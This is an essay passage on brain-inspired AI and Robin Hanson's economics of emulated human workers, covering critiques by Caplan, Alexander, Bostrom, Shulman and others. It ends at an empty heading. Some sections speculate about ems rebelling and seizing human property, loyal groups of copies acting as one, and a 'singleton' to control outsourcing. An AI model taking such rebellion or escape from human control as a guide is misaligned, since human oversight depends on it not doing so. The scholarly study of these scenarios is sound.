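Most brain-inspired AI borrows much less from the brain than a whole learning system. In *Towards Neurocognitive-Inspired Intelligence*, Amiri Golilarz, Al Khatib and Rahimi (2025) argue that it usually imitates the brain's structure, such as layers of simple units working in parallel, and neglects functions such as attention and working memory.

Spaun is an exception. Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada published it in 2012. The model has 2.5 million leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, about 0.003 per cent as many as a human brain, arranged in groups that stand for regions such as visual cortex, prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia. It sees small images of digits and symbols and answers by drawing with a simulated arm.

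Spaun can do eight tasks and switch between them without being reprogrammed. It copies handwriting, recognises digits, learns which of three options gives the most reward, recalls lists, counts, answers questions about a list, spots patterns in strings of symbols, and completes number patterns like those in some intelligence tests.

Spaun's failures are more interesting than its successes because they resemble people's. When Spaun recalls a list, it remembers the first and last digits better than those in the middle, as people do. It stores the whole list as one combined pattern, so the items interfere with one another, and longer lists are harder. Spaun also takes longer to count further, and its speed is within the range for people counting silently. A program that added the numbers would get the same answers without the delay. Pylyshyn's strict standard calls for this kind of evidence.

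Spaun is less like a human in its learning and motives. Eliasmith's team calculated nearly all of its connections in advance, and rewards change them only in the task with three options. Spaun can't learn an entirely new task, and nothing it does resembles wanting company. It has some human limits of memory but little human learning, which makes it almost the reverse of the machine Byrnes worries about.

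### Human-like answers from ordinary networks

Conventional networks can match people in some ways without a brain-inspired design. The best-known example is Centaur, a model of human choices. Marcel Binz and colleagues made it in 2025 by training Meta's language model Llama on data from 160 psychology experiments with about 60,000 participants. In nearly all the experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data more accurately than psychologists' own models did. It still worked when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with flying carpets.

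But the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall as many as 256 digits, while most people manage about seven. A transformer stores every token separately, so nothing in its architecture makes the eighth digit harder to recall than the seventh. Centaur's makers could remove this difference from people by training it on more digit-recall data. Centaur would then stop at about seven digits because it had learned to imitate people, whereas Spaun loses digits because of how it stores them.

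Changde Du and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model and a model that also takes images organise 1,854 everyday objects. They gave each model sets of three objects and asked which was the odd one out, collecting 4.7 million answers in all. They then looked for a list of numbers for each object that would explain the choices. They calculated the similarity of two objects by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the products, and assumed that the chance of a pair being picked as the most alike grows exponentially with its similarity.

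Suppose the lists contain just two numbers, one for how animal-like an object is and one for how much it has to do with transport. A dog might have 2 and 0, a bicycle 0 and 2, and a horse 1.5 and 1. The similarity is 3 for horse and dog, 2 for horse and bicycle, and 0 for dog and bicycle. The model would pick the bicycle as the odd one out about 70.5 per cent of the time, the dog 26 per cent and the horse 3.5 per cent.

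Du and colleagues needed 66 numbers per object. Many of these had an obvious meaning, such as whether something is an animal or food, and similar analyses of people's choices had produced comparable ones. The researchers inferred the numbers from the models' choices, so on their own the numbers only summarise behaviour. They therefore also compared the numbers with brain scans, and found that they matched patterns in regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. But the models relied more on an object's category, while people also used its appearance.

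This is reasonable evidence of some shared representations, but much weaker evidence of shared operations. Cannell notes that many different learning algorithms produce features like those in the cortex when they train on suitable images. He takes this as support for a universal learner, but it also means that we can't tell from such features which algorithm produced them in a network, or whether the brain uses the same one.

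### Different mistakes

Mistakes are often more informative. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and closely related questions.

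The researchers at Google built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it can't show how common such errors are in ordinary use. Errors in visual perception made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving a model more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. This may be because some details never make it into the model's internal version of the picture, so it can't recover them by reasoning, whereas a person who isn't sure about a mug can look at it again.

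Two other tests support this interpretation. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that call for visual intuition. In 53 per cent of them the model misperceived what was in the picture, in 41 per cent it wrongly inferred what the picture didn't show directly, and in only 5 per cent it made an error in abstract reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed the same 461 of 2,876 questions on each of three tries, including 61.8 per cent of the counting questions. Errors that so many models share are more likely to come from something they have in common than from one company's training.

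These results don't show that people see better than models in general. In *FlowBench* (2026), the best models beat people on questions about the layout of a scene after something has moved. That comparison is rough because people and models answered different sets of questions.

| Share of correct answers | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations, such as which object is closer | 87.2% | 94.2% | 89.5% |
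| Thresholds, such as how many objects are near another | 71.3% | 85.6% | 80.6% |

In this test, people answered 84 per cent of questions correctly when the movement didn't change the answer, but only 68.5 per cent when it did. When the movement changed the order of objects in depth, they scored 54 per cent, and every wrong answer would have been right before the movement. They seem to have gone on using the old scene. A machine that tracked scenes as people do should make the same mistake at about the same rate, even if its overall score were higher. Comparing these errors would be a much better test of shared process than comparing total scores, because a model can match people's total score while making entirely different errors.

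### Learning and motives without the brain's design

Language models differ from people most clearly in how they learn. A model reads far more text in training than anyone could in a lifetime, and its connections usually stay fixed afterwards. It can use a new fact during a conversation but won't have it in the next conversation unless a program saves it, whereas a person can remember a single encounter for years.

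Motives are harder to judge, because a language model can write like someone who wants friends without having a drive that rewards having friends. According to Byrnes, language models get their abilities overwhelmingly by imitating what people have written, which is quite different from how people copy one another. A child imitates an older sister because he admires her or wants what she has, whereas training makes a language model more likely to produce the words that a person produced in the same situation.

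Byrnes also thinks that because these models learn by imitation, they can't really figure out things people don't already know. That looks wrong for mathematics at least. Kelly and colleagues cite AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. Companies now also train models with rewards for correct answers and completed tasks, so not everything a model does comes from imitation. These rewards are much more like payment for finished work than like social approval.

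A language model trained on enough of the architect's letters might write a reply to an angry client that her colleagues would take for hers. A machine with her brain's learning rules and a reward for paid invoices might write a worse letter on its first day. It would learn from the client's answer much as she would, but its reward would give it no reason to keep dealing with the client once the invoice was paid.

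## What economic studies of emulated workers assume about their minds

A working emulation of the architect would have her own reasons for dealing with a client, and anyone with enough computers could run a thousand copies of her. Robin Hanson explored what might follow in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and the book *The Age of Em* (2016). He uses "em" to mean an emulated person who runs as software and can work and be copied. In both works he assumes, without trying to show it, that an em would think like a human, and asks what such people would do once copying was cheap.

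In his 1994 article, Hanson assumes that researchers learn to model small parts of the brain, such as synapses and cells, while they still know little about its larger organisation. In his book, an em mimics the signals in a particular person's brain and has that person's mental habits. Engineers can make a few useful tweaks to an em but can't redesign it, because they still understand brains too poorly. Hanson uses this limited understanding to explain both why companies would copy brains instead of designing minds and why the copies would stay human.

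When Hanson predicts that ems would take breaks, he applies a finding about people to something he has defined as mentally the same. If the emulations people build don't fit that definition, the prediction can fail even if his economics is correct. He acknowledges this risk, and thinks copies that are "not-quite good-enough", perhaps because they get the hormonal control of emotion wrong, would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

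In his answer to Mandelbaum, Hanson required only that an em behave as the original person would. But many of his forecasts concern situations no human has been in, such as having a million identical colleagues. Facts about people can reliably predict what ems would do in those situations only if ems share the processes that explain those facts. For example, a break helps a tired person because of how brains work, but a program that had only learned to imitate office workers might take breaks without benefiting from them.

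### How copying lowers wages

Hanson's 1994 example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, which would start without her job, spouse or possessions. She might agree if she thought the copy would earn enough to have a life worth living. If lawyers' pay is high, the copy could borrow the money for its own computer and repay it from its wages. Lawyers who reason this way will keep agreeing to more copies until pay falls to the lowest amount they would accept.

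Suppose, to use invented numbers, that clients spend a total of $100,000 an hour on contract law, however cheap it gets, and 1,000 human lawyers share the work. Running one em costs $5 an hour for hardware, power and cooling. The first em thinks its life is worth living if it earns at least $10 an hour, $5 of which covers those running costs. Human lawyers find other work or retire if their pay drops below $40 an hour.

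| Lawyers at work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people | $100 |
| 1,000 people and 1,000 copies of the first em | $50 |
| 10,000 copies of the first em | $10 |
| About 16,700 copies of a second em, who accepts $6 | $6 |

The second em is no better at law than the first, but she takes over the profession because she is content with less, and nearly every contract lawyer then has her tastes. Copying has changed what a typical lawyer wants, even though no individual lawyer has come to want different things. Hanson describes this as Darwinian evolution at high speed, and expects the most common values to be those of the few early uploads whose values are most extreme. He thinks ems would give up only frills rather than end up as poor as possible, because an em who spends money on something that makes her more productive can afford more copies than one who doesn't.

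The argument requires competition. If only one lawyer were willing to be copied, she could keep her pay up by limiting the number of copies. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em by the time 1,000 people have been scanned and 1,000 useful tweaks are available. In the example, that means $20 an hour or less. A 2016 review, also called *The Age of Em*, asks whether wages would be 50 per cent above subsistence or only 1 per cent. In the example, that would leave each copy with either $2.50 or 5 cents an hour to spare.

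Most extra pay for talent would disappear too. In a passage of the book reproduced on the economics website Econlib, Hanson points out that copying makes the most skilled workers as plentiful as any others. Employers now hire few lawyers because lawyers are expensive, but they would then hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

This part of the analysis assumes very little about the lawyer's mind beyond that she remembers her law and will accept some wage. It doesn't depend on her getting bored, falling in love or having a limited memory.

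### How facts about people become forecasts about ems

Hanson's predictions about daily life depend much more on ems having human minds. He expects ems to be workaholics, perhaps working 12 hours of each day as they experience it, because they are poor and competition is fierce. He still expects them to rest, and in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a reply to a critic, he says that breaks make people more productive even when motivation isn't the problem. He also expects ems' minds to age, becoming less flexible as they adapt to their surroundings. Within a few centuries of experience, an em could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. Most working ems would be near their peak, which he puts at a subjective age of 50 or more, so he expects them to share traits of older people today, such as being more trusting and less neurotic.

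Much of the work would fall to "spurs", copies made at the start of a workday that end or retire when it is over. An em who works 12 hours in 24 costs twice as much per working hour as a spur that exists only for those 12 hours. For an eight-hour day, the em costs three times as much. This matches Hanson's estimate that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. The disadvantage is that when a spur ends, whatever it learned is lost.

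Hanson expects ems to form two main kinds of group, clans and work teams. A clan would consist of all the copies of one person, who would trust one another more than identical twins do now. A work team would contain members of different clans. For common jobs, employers would copy a whole team at once, and its members would mostly socialise with one another until they ended or retired together. Hanson also expects ems to value honour, hierarchy and religion more than people in rich countries do, because poor farming societies have tended to hold such values. This prediction requires much more than an accurate copy of a brain, since it assumes that poverty would affect people in virtual offices much as it affected people in villages.

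Hanson's forecast that ems would accept being copied and deleted has the least direct support, because nobody has ever faced the choice. In 1994 he imagined offering people a copy that might earn a lot but would probably run out of money and be evicted from its computer. He thought many would refuse because they would see eviction as death, while others might feel it was like forgetting a party because they drank too much. He expects the second attitude to become normal because people who hold it will make more copies. The forecast therefore requires only a few capable people, not a majority, to feel this way and to keep feeling this way when it happens to them.

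### Copying the best person in a million

In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans. In his book, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, whose members are about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He expects these ems to be smart, gritty, conscientious, agreeable, married, religious and good at getting up early, because such people tend to be more productive.

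It helps to work out how unusual this workforce would be. Suppose employers care about one trait, say the ability to concentrate, which follows a normal distribution. On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about half of all people score between 90 and 110. The best person in a million stands about 4.75 standard deviations above the average, so she scores

100 + 4.75 × 15 ≈ 171

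If employers make a million copies of a worker who scores 171, the average score of the workforce is 171, with no variation at the moment of copying.

Her other traits would depend on how strongly they correlate with concentration. If patience has a correlation of 0.3 with it, her expected patience is 0.3 × 4.75, or about 1.4 standard deviations above average, which is a score of 121. Traits with no connection to concentration could be anything. If she hates talking on the telephone, her million copies would hate it too. Copying one person therefore produces a workforce that is unusual even in ways no employer considered.

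Most jobs call for more than one strength. If two traits are independent, a person in the top thousandth on both is also one in a million, but she needs to be only 3.09 standard deviations above average on each, for a score of 146. She would be much less extreme on either trait than someone who is one in a million on a single trait, though still very different from a typical colleague.

All of these workers would have human cognitive structure. The woman who scores 171 can concentrate longer than other people, but she still tires, forgets, and learns from experience through the same brain mechanisms. Her behaviour is hard to predict from psychology experiments, however, because a study of 10,000 randomly chosen people has only about a 1 per cent chance of including anyone that extreme on a given trait. A result that holds for the participants may not hold for her.

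### Who would employers copy?

Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan centred his criticism on this problem. Writing on Econlib (2016), he accepted emulation for the sake of argument and asked why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who would serve without complaint. If they did, he argued, most of Hanson's details would be roughly the opposite of the truth. *Caplan Audits Age of Em* quotes his later estimate that at least 90 per cent of the details are wrong if employers copy such people and treat them as slaves.

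Caplan thinks slavery is likely because most people wouldn't regard ems as human, and humans would at first control which brains to copy and the conditions the copies woke up in. In a second Econlib post (2016), he describes an employer who makes a few dozen copies of a worker and threatens their lives to find out how much they can do. The employer then knows how much to demand from all the other copies. He adds in a third Econlib post (2016) that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners spend nothing on frightening them.

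Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em* that workers have always varied in how hard they work and how readily they obey. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. He thinks we could understand somewhat more submissive ems by comparing them with ourselves, as we still do with those men. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he reported that he had read about the economics of slavery and found no reason to think all ems would be slaves or would be too docile to have human-like personalities.

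The book also argues that slavery wouldn't be widespread because owning workers isn't very profitable when free ones are so cheap. In the lawyer example, an owner who paid an em nothing beyond her running costs would save $5 an hour on the first em but only $1 on the second. Hanson's argument is therefore strong if wages end up 1 per cent above subsistence and quite weak if they end up at four times subsistence.

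Caplan and Hanson disagree about which humans employers would choose, and neither has data on which kind of person would be most profitable to copy. The answer probably differs from job to job. An employer might prefer a docile person to check invoices and an ambitious one to win clients. Caplan's objection is compatible with Hanson's premise about the structure of em minds, because the workaholics Caplan describes are a real type of human. It mainly casts doubt on Hanson's forecasts about marriage, religion and office politics.

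Caplan and Hanson also disagree about whether threats of pain would make ems more productive. Caplan points out that free workers can quit if an employer hurts them, but slaves can't, and that even Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution. Hanson replies that threats seem to help only with routine physical work, and that they don't drive the few hundred most productive people alive, whom he considers the best guide to ems. The Soviet example shows that frightened people can do creative work, but not that fear made them better at it.

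In *Book Review* (2016), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander objected that employers would change the structure of em minds. He predicted that they would quickly remove most of their ems' sexual desire, give them stimulants, and continue until the ems never thought about anything except the task and were "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman". Hanson thinks such workers would be less productive, because people whose minds wander sometimes notice a problem nobody had looked for, and those who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. He adds that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding full-time job, is the kind of person an em economy would copy, pretty much as he is. This is a fair reply about jobs that need judgement, but it is less convincing about a spur that exists for an hour to check one document,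 because that copy has no need to build relationships.

Hanson and Caplan also disagree about the speed of change. Hanson assumes an em economy would double every month, making it 4,096 times as large after a year. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's present growth rate, because zoning, regulation and scarce resources would get in the way. Hanson says similar obstacles delayed farming and industry but didn't prevent them. If Caplan is right, wages would also fall more slowly, because there can't be 16,700 em lawyers until factories have built the computers to run them.

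Caplan also worries that ems might seize human property. Ems would typically run about 1,000 times as fast as people, so many generations of them would pass in one of our years. If each generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of rebelling, the chance of a rebellion within 100 generations would be about 40 per cent. Hanson says he offered only "a reasonable hope" that humans would keep their wealth. Caplan thinks the danger would disappear if employers copied docile people, so his forecast depends on whose brains they scan.

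### Would emulation come first?

Hanson's 1994 paper, whose title begins with "if", considers a future in which ordinary AI proves extremely hard. The book assumes that when ems arrive, other AI will be less than halfway to human ability. He based this on an estimate in *Researcher Returns Diminish* that AI research would need two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield. If it needs three centuries and the economy doubles every 15 years, the remaining progress would take 20 doublings. If ems appeared halfway through, ten doublings would be left. An em economy that doubled monthly would complete them in ten months, which an em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience as more than 800 years.

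Forecasts from that period put emulation around the middle of this century. Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, judged that it would most likely exist by 2063. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumed that emulation needs enough computing power, a way to scan a human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. He drew a random arrival date for each, took the latest of the three, and repeated this 100,000 times. In the runs where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064. Half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and 2.4 per cent came before 2040.

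Sandberg warns that these results largely reflect his own guesses. In 20 per cent of runs computers never became powerful enough, and with a different set of data on past computers that figure rose to 51 per cent. In his model, how suddenly wages would fall depends on which technology comes last. In 56 per cent of the scenarios it was computing power. A million dollars would then buy at most one emulation at the start, and wages would fall gradually as computers improved. If neuroscience came last, computers would already be cheap, and the same money might buy hundreds of emulations at once, or vastly more, giving the lawyers in the example hardly any warning.

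Forecasts of AGI from ordinary AI now fall well before 2064. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers had a median forecast of 2047, and some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years.

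Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people with relevant expertise about "digital minds", meaning computer systems that can have experiences. The median participant gave a 50 per cent chance that the first would come from machine learning and a 15 per cent chance that it would be a brain simulation. These figures don't directly show how likely emulation is to arrive before AGI, because an AI with no experiences could do everyone's job without counting as a digital mind. Participants also gave a median chance of 27.5 per cent that a digital mind of any kind would arrive before AGI. Someone who accepts that figure and thinks an emulation would be conscious should give emulation before AGI a lower chance, because the figure also covers digital minds produced by machine learning. Caviola and Saad caution that their participants probably take digital minds more seriously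 than most experts do.

Hanson has bet on emulation. Barnett, in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether ems would come before AI designed from scratch. By October 2024, 71 forecasters together gave Hanson a 3 per cent chance of winning.

A 2026 memo, *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition*, reaches a similar conclusion. It predicts that human emulation will arrive after AGI, and that it will take at least about a year even with a superintelligent AI's help, because machines would still have to slice, stain and image real tissue. One emulation might need around 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which could instead run at least 1,250 copies of a leading AI model. The processors would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior office worker. If the emulation ran at human speed, the price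 of computing would have to halve about eight times before employers saved money by emulating the worker.

These cost estimates are rough, and better software could greatly reduce the costs. There is much less doubt that other advanced AI will come before ems. Language models already write software and prove theorems, while researchers have not yet mapped the whole brain of a mouse. Hanson's scenario, in which other AI is less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, is now very unlikely.

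In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson defends his book without assuming that ems will come first. He argues that old technologies often survive beside new ones when the jobs they do are varied enough, as walking has survived the car. Ems could run on the same improving hardware as other software, so they might keep some kinds of mental work for a long time. Even if they earned only 10 per cent of the world's income, he thinks the book would describe their lives fairly well. He therefore raised his estimate of the chance that the book would be a useful guide from at least 5 per cent to 80 per cent.

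He assumed that AI would improve slowly, as specialised tools accumulated. But the same few language models now draft contracts, write programs and answer medical questions, which leaves fewer parts of the economy where an older technology could survive. Access to the same hardware is also less of an advantage if an em needs a thousand times as much of it.

### If ordinary AI comes first

The wage argument holds up best because it doesn't depend on workers having human minds. Suppose a company develops an AI contract lawyer that costs $1 an hour to run. It has no spouse to miss and no minimum standard of living, so competition between sellers can push the price of an hour's work down to about $1. The em who took over the profession at $6 an hour would lose it, and she couldn't win it back by accepting less because she costs $5 an hour to run. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the era of uploads would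 end once human-level AI was available at a competitive hardware cost, so that era may never begin if such AI comes first.

| Part of Hanson's analysis | Depends on a human-like mind? | If ordinary AI comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Copying drives pay towards running costs | No | Applies to AI workers, perhaps more strongly |
| Employers train one worker and copy it many times | No | Companies already do this with language models |
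| Copies share the same strengths and quirks | No | Applies to copies of any one AI |
| Workers need breaks, and retire when they become inflexible | Yes | Applies only to ems |
| Poverty makes workers value honour, hierarchy and religion | Yes | Applies to ems only if they are poor |
| Most workers accept the end of a short-lived copy | Partly, since it relies on a few people's attitudes | An AI's attitude would depend on its training |

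His practical advice also still holds. In 1994 he told readers to own a variety of assets and not to rely on wages, and he noted that the same strategy suits a world where AI arrives before uploads.

The forecasts about rest, friendship and ageing would still apply to any ems that people did make, as long as the copies were faithful. But people would probably make them for different reasons. The memo concludes that an emulation would be worth its cost only where somebody specifically needs a human, such as one particular person with that person's values. A client who has known the architect for years might pay for her opinion even though an AI could design the same house for a few dollars. Her willingness to work for $6 an hour would matter much less, and so would her rank among a million other architects. The client would be paying for her memories and judgement and so, unlike Hanson's employers,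 would have a reason to ask whether the copy really thinks as she did.

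## How copying, selection and editing could change emulated minds

A copy of the architect might think exactly as she did on its first day and quite differently a few years later. People change too, but an em's owner might change it in ways nobody can change a person, by replacing part of its brain with a cheaper version, restoring it to yesterday's state, or connecting its memories to a colleague's. Where ems compete for work, profitable changes will tend to spread.

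### Cheaper parts

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described how competition could take an uploaded mind apart. In his scenario, uploads learn to split their abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard are more productive because they can work with more partners, so the standard spreads. Uploads then begin to rent skills instead of keeping their own. The architect's copy might rent an arithmetic module for its cost estimates, then a language module for its letters, and finally an executive module that uses the copy's goals to decide which projects to accept. Bostrom compares uploads who insist on doing their own thinking to people who grow their own vegetables. Such uploads may enjoy it, but they would be less efficient and would lose out over time.

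People leave arithmetic to calculators, but their brains don't use less energy as a result. An em pays for the computation its brain uses, so it saves money by switching off whatever it no longer needs. The essay *Technology will destroy human nature* lists our inability to outsource our thinking among the limits that have preserved human nature.

Suppose one module uses 20 per cent of an em's computation, and a rented replacement does the same work at a tenth of the cost. That part of the mind now costs 2 per cent of the old total, so running costs fall by 18 per cent. The contract lawyer who took over her profession by accepting $6 an hour would see her running costs fall from $5 an hour to $4.10. She could keep her usual $1 and charge $5.10. A rival with an unmodified brain who matched that price would keep only 10 cents an hour. If the lawyer replaced a second module of the same size,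 she could charge $4.20, which wouldn't cover the rival's running costs even if the rival kept nothing for herself.

After the first replacement, clients might notice only that the lawyer had stopped making human mistakes in arithmetic. Later replacements could remove her memory limits, her way of learning and eventually her motives. Bostrom worries most about a society in which no conscious minds remain, but human cognitive structure could disappear well before consciousness did. In a second scenario, he imagines uploads that stay conscious but lose their interest in humour, love and play because these no longer give them an advantage. Such interests might survive as a way of showing off, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubts this, because uploads don't need to attract mates to reproduce, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly.

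He doesn't claim that any of this will happen. A mathematics module might have to fit the language module, and both might have to fit the executive module, in which case the most efficient package could be about the size of a human mind. To see how far this need to fit would protect human structure, suppose a mind has five equal modules, each of which exchanges information with the other four. Translating between two modules takes 5 per cent of the mind's original computation if at least one of them is a replacement.

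| Modules replaced | Saved on modules | Spent on translation | New running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 20% | 102% |
| 2 | 36% | 35% | 99% |
| 3 | 54% | 45% | 91% |
| 4 | 72% | 50% | 78% |
| 5 | 90% | 50% | 60% |

Replacing the first module loses money, so an em that changed one module at a time would never start. But replacing all five cuts the cost by 40 per cent. The need for modules to fit together closely can therefore block gradual change without preventing wholesale replacement of the human design, although a mind with no original modules would be a different AI.

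Bostrom's preferred remedy is to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds of the kind we value. In the lawyer's case, a tax of 90 cents an hour on the first module would cancel the saving. He thinks trying to prevent other kinds of mind from appearing would fail, because even if uploads checked every copy for errors, new combinations of modules might have unexpected effects, and some people alive today would gladly outsource their thinking. If only one country taxed outsourcing, it would fall behind its rivals, so he concludes that only a "singleton" could control the process. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, such as a democratic world government or a dictatorship.

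### Groups of copies that act as one

Selection can also work on groups of unedited ems. Shulman used "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for its aims, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). Such a group could save a worker's state when she was most alert, run a fresh copy for each short job and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Ems who cared mainly about their own survival would rather escape deletion, and in a competitive market they might become unable to afford their hardware.

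The group would also choose its members for loyalty. It could test copies with staged temptations, observe their software directly, and keep the saved state of one that passed. Experience might later change a copy's values, so the group would delete each copy after a limited time and start again from that saved state.

People who would accept this might not be hard to find. Shulman cites a survey about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers risk death for their country. Even an upload who cared only about her own future copies would want those copies to care about one another.

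These resets would preserve much of human cognitive structure. A worker who restarts every hour from the same saved state never ages or gradually changes what she wants. She also never benefits from the previous day's experience, so the group keeps her human way of learning but makes little use of it.

The group as a whole could still behave unlike anything human. Shulman imagines a surprise attack that would destroy an enemy but kill 90 per cent of the attacker's own population. That would be a disaster for ordinary individuals, but a superorganism could treat it as another round of deletion and replacement. Shulman (2010) compared such groups to the social insects in the abstract of an Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. The psychology of one em might be a poor guide to what a million loyal copies would do, just as knowing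 how one ant behaves doesn't tell you what a colony will do.

Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that ems could get most of these benefits from property, contracts and trade. An em could agree before it was copied that its life would end when its money ran out, without sharing the values of any larger group. He also points out that evolution has long shaped people to be loyal members of small teams, so making them more loyal might weaken other traits, such as mental agility. In both nature and business, small groups share values much more fully than large ones. He therefore expects em organisations to be somewhat larger than ours, and sees no reason for them to take over a civilisation.

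No past organisation could restore its members from a saved state, which weakens the historical comparison. Hanson's point about learning is stronger. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. A group that restarts everyone from a single all-rounder could therefore lose to specialists at every task.

### Joining minds together

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) considered how separate minds could merge. The two halves of a human brain communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. When surgeons cut these fibres, each half can end up with its own knowledge and attention. Sotala and Valpola think that connecting two brains with a similar number of fibres would merge their minds. The largest array they mention for living people had 96 electrodes, but emulations wouldn't need electrodes. If two emulated brains ran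 on the same computer, adding a connection between them might be no different from adding one within a single brain.

A merged mind might attend to one thing at a time or to several, depending on how its designers connected it. Areas of the cortex compete over what to represent, and each area's signals favour matching representations in the others, so many areas settle on the same object. Two directly connected brains would probably do the same, and would then share one focus of attention and two sets of memories. An artificial extension of the cortex could instead keep several patterns of activity separate while they drew on the same memories, which would let the mind attend to several things at once. People following a basketball game often fail to notice a man in a gorilla suit walking through it. A merged mind with one focus could still miss him, but one with several could follow the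 ball and watch for anything unexpected, so it would have lost a basic human limit.

Merging emulated minds could be very useful. An economist joined to a physicist might notice a connection that neither would have known to ask about. But each brain would first have to learn what the other's signals meant, which might take days but could well take years.

Combining what two copies have learned may also be harder than connecting them. Sotala and Valpola suggest adding up the changes that separate streams of thought make to shared synapses. Suppose a synapse has a strength of 40, and one copy's experience raises it to 50 while the other's lowers it to 30. Adding the two changes brings it back to 40, and both lessons may be lost. If the copies had changed different synapses, both lessons might survive. Hanson's doubt about merging specialists is therefore reasonable, though it applies less to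 copies that separated only an hour ago.

Some minds would refuse to merge, to protect their secrets or their sense of identity. Others might merge and regret it, as in Sotala and Valpola's example of two communists who discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy could also design a faulty mind to join a group and damage it.

Selection might still favour ems that are willing to be copied or merged. Sotala and Valpola note that if the best worker in a field were only 0.1 per cent better than the second best, and didn't mind being copied, every employer might choose her. A similarly small benefit from merging could fill the world with minds that cared little about remaining separate people and traded memories as bacteria trade genes. The pressure to merge is the most speculative of the pressures on ems, since Sotala and Valpola deliberately leave out most of the details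 of how merging would be done.

### Why brains might resist editing

Renting modules and merging minds both require engineers to find parts of a brain that can be cleanly separated from the rest. Hanson thinks there may be few. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, he attributes this to the different limits that programmers and evolution face. A programmer with plenty of computer memory can write a new block of code that depends little on the rest. Evolution couldn't do that, because extra brain tissue takes up space and energy. It had to keep reorganising what was already there, and over a very long time this produced code that is well integrated but tangled. Brains also mix things that engineers usually separate, such as memory with processing and learning with doing. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson therefore allows for only "a limited set of tweaks" to early ems.

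Hanson expects this to affect which jobs ems keep. Their tangled, well-integrated code suits broad tasks that depend on many others, so they would keep those and leave narrow, quickly changing tasks to ordinary software. The architect's copy might leave cost estimates to software and still decide what the building should be like. This is a mild form of the outsourcing Bostrom describes, because a recognisably human mind stays in charge.

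In a 2016 mailing list exchange, Rafal Smigrodzki argued that brains are modular and grow from a fairly small number of principles. He pointed out that a few hundred electrodes and some software can move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and spinal cord. Hanson (2016) replied in *Critical take on The Age of Em* that this one case doesn't show that brains are more modular than most software. He compared editing a brain to extracting a general-purpose financial program from dozens of old ones without the original source code.

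The electrodes show that engineers can replace some of the machinery between a decision and a movement. Similarly, ready-made controllers moved the legs of Eon's fly. Neither case shows whether anyone could replace the part that makes the decision. Smigrodzki's point about a few principles is more promising, but it applies best to growing a new mind. The architect's adult brain already contains decades of learning, and an engineer couldn't work out from a short description of how it grew which connections were safe to change.

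Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, doesn't expect the resistance to last forever. He predicts that the em economy will gradually find larger changes that make ems more productive. He also expects engineers to get better at separating parts of em brains and explaining how they work, and they may then build similar parts into ordinary robots. Bostrom's modules would still arrive, but later and in smaller steps.

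These changes might still arrive soon in calendar time. Extrapolating roughly from earlier eras, *The Age of Em* estimates that the em era would last a year or two, which a typical em running 1,000 times as fast as a human would experience as one or two thousand years. Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* says that such an age may soon turn into something far more radical, possibly one of Bostrom's scenarios.

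### What experiments on copies would teach

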